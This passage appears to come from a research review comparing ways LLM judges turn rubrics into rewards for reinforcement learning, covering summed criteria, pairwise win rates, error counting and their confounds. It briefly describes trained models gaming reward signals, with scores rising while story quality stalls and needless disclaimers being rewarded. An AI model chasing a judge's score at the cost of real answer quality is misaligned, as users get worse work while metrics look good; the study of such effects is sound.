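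This reward steadily reduced false claims without greatly increasing omissions. The two overall scores reduced false claims faster, but they also made the descriptions shorter and less complete. Here, overall scoring produced the caution one would expect from error counting. The error count included omissions, and a description with no listed differences got a neutral reward instead of full marks, so the model couldn't score well by saying little. Because the training judge, Gemini 3 Pro, also did the final error analysis, the result may partly reflect which errors it tends to detect.

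### Summing comparisons instead of yes-or-no verdicts

An experiment on fiction shows that summing criteria isn't always harmful. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to write short stories. When a judge scored each story against a fixed rubric, the reward kept rising but the quality of the stories soon levelled off.

Their alternative has the judge compare stories in pairs on one criterion at a time. A story's reward for a criterion is the share of the other stories it beats. Training begins with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest gets half the weight and the older ones share the rest, so three criteria have weights of ¼, ¼ and ½. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, stories from the model trained this way beat the untrained model's 73.9% of the time, compared with 57.5% for a model trained on the fixed rubric. Human readers preferred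 the pairwise-trained model's stories 70.5% of the time.

The method also improved on the untrained model by 25.4% on the HealthBench questions with criteria that physicians had agreed on. Summing yes-or-no verdicts had cut Qwen3-4B's score on the same questions by more than half. Comparing answers may explain the difference. An answer that only names a test meets a criterion about mentioning it, but should lose a comparison with an answer that explains when to get the test. However, Motwani and colleagues changed the judge's task, the order of the criteria and their weights all at once, so their main comparison can't separate these effects.

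Comparing answers also puts all criteria on the same scale. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) notes that equally weighted criteria can have unequal influence on a sum, even when the judge correctly separates answers that meet them from answers that don't. Suppose meeting one criterion raises its score from 0.4 to 0.6, while meeting another raises its score from 0.1 to 0.9. Meeting the second then adds four times as much to the total. With win rates, every criterion has the same average score, one half.

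The table sets out the main differences between the experiments.

| Experiment | What the researchers varied | Main result | What else may have affected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gunjal and colleagues | Plain overall mark, sum of criteria, or one mark after reading the criteria | One mark after reading the criteria did best | The plain judge saw no reference answer, and HealthBench also grades with lists |
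| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* | How the same criteria become a score | The sum lost the most appropriateness, but every rule lost some | Model judges disagreed about the size of the loss, and rubrics differed between fields |
| Ikezogwo and colleagues | Overall score, sum of criteria, explicit error list, or silent error count | The silent count did best, narrowly ahead of the overall score | The two leading prompts were similar, and the main measure counts errors |
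| *ClaimDiff-RL* | Overall score or explicit error list including omissions | The error list preserved more detail | The training judge also did the final error analysis |
| Motwani and colleagues | Fixed rubric, or paired comparisons on gradually added criteria | The comparisons kept improving the stories for longer | Several parts of the method changed together |

### Between counting and overall judgement

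Several of the best rules in these experiments combine the two kinds of grading. In implicit aggregation, the judge has a written list of criteria but decides how much each one matters for a given answer. In implicit error counting, the judge looks for particular faults but decides how much they should lower the score. ProRubric comes close to combining them too, because the judge gives one verdict on a whole group of requirements.

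This combination gives the judge specific things to check without giving each a fixed weight, so in the bicarbonate example the judge can count a dangerous dose more heavily than a correct formula.

The drawback of a combined score is that nobody can see how the judge reached it. If a model trained on a sum of criterion scores starts adding needless disclaimers, a developer can find the criterion that rewarded them and change its weight. With a combined score, the developer can rewrite the judge's instructions but can't be sure how the judge will apply them.

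These experiments also don't show that a judge told to count errors silently does so. It may form a general impression, as a holistic judge would, and the mention of errors may only make it stricter. Researchers could test this by adding known errors to an answer one at a time. If the judge is counting, errors of similar severity should each lower the score by a similar amount, whether the rest of the answer is dull or excellent.
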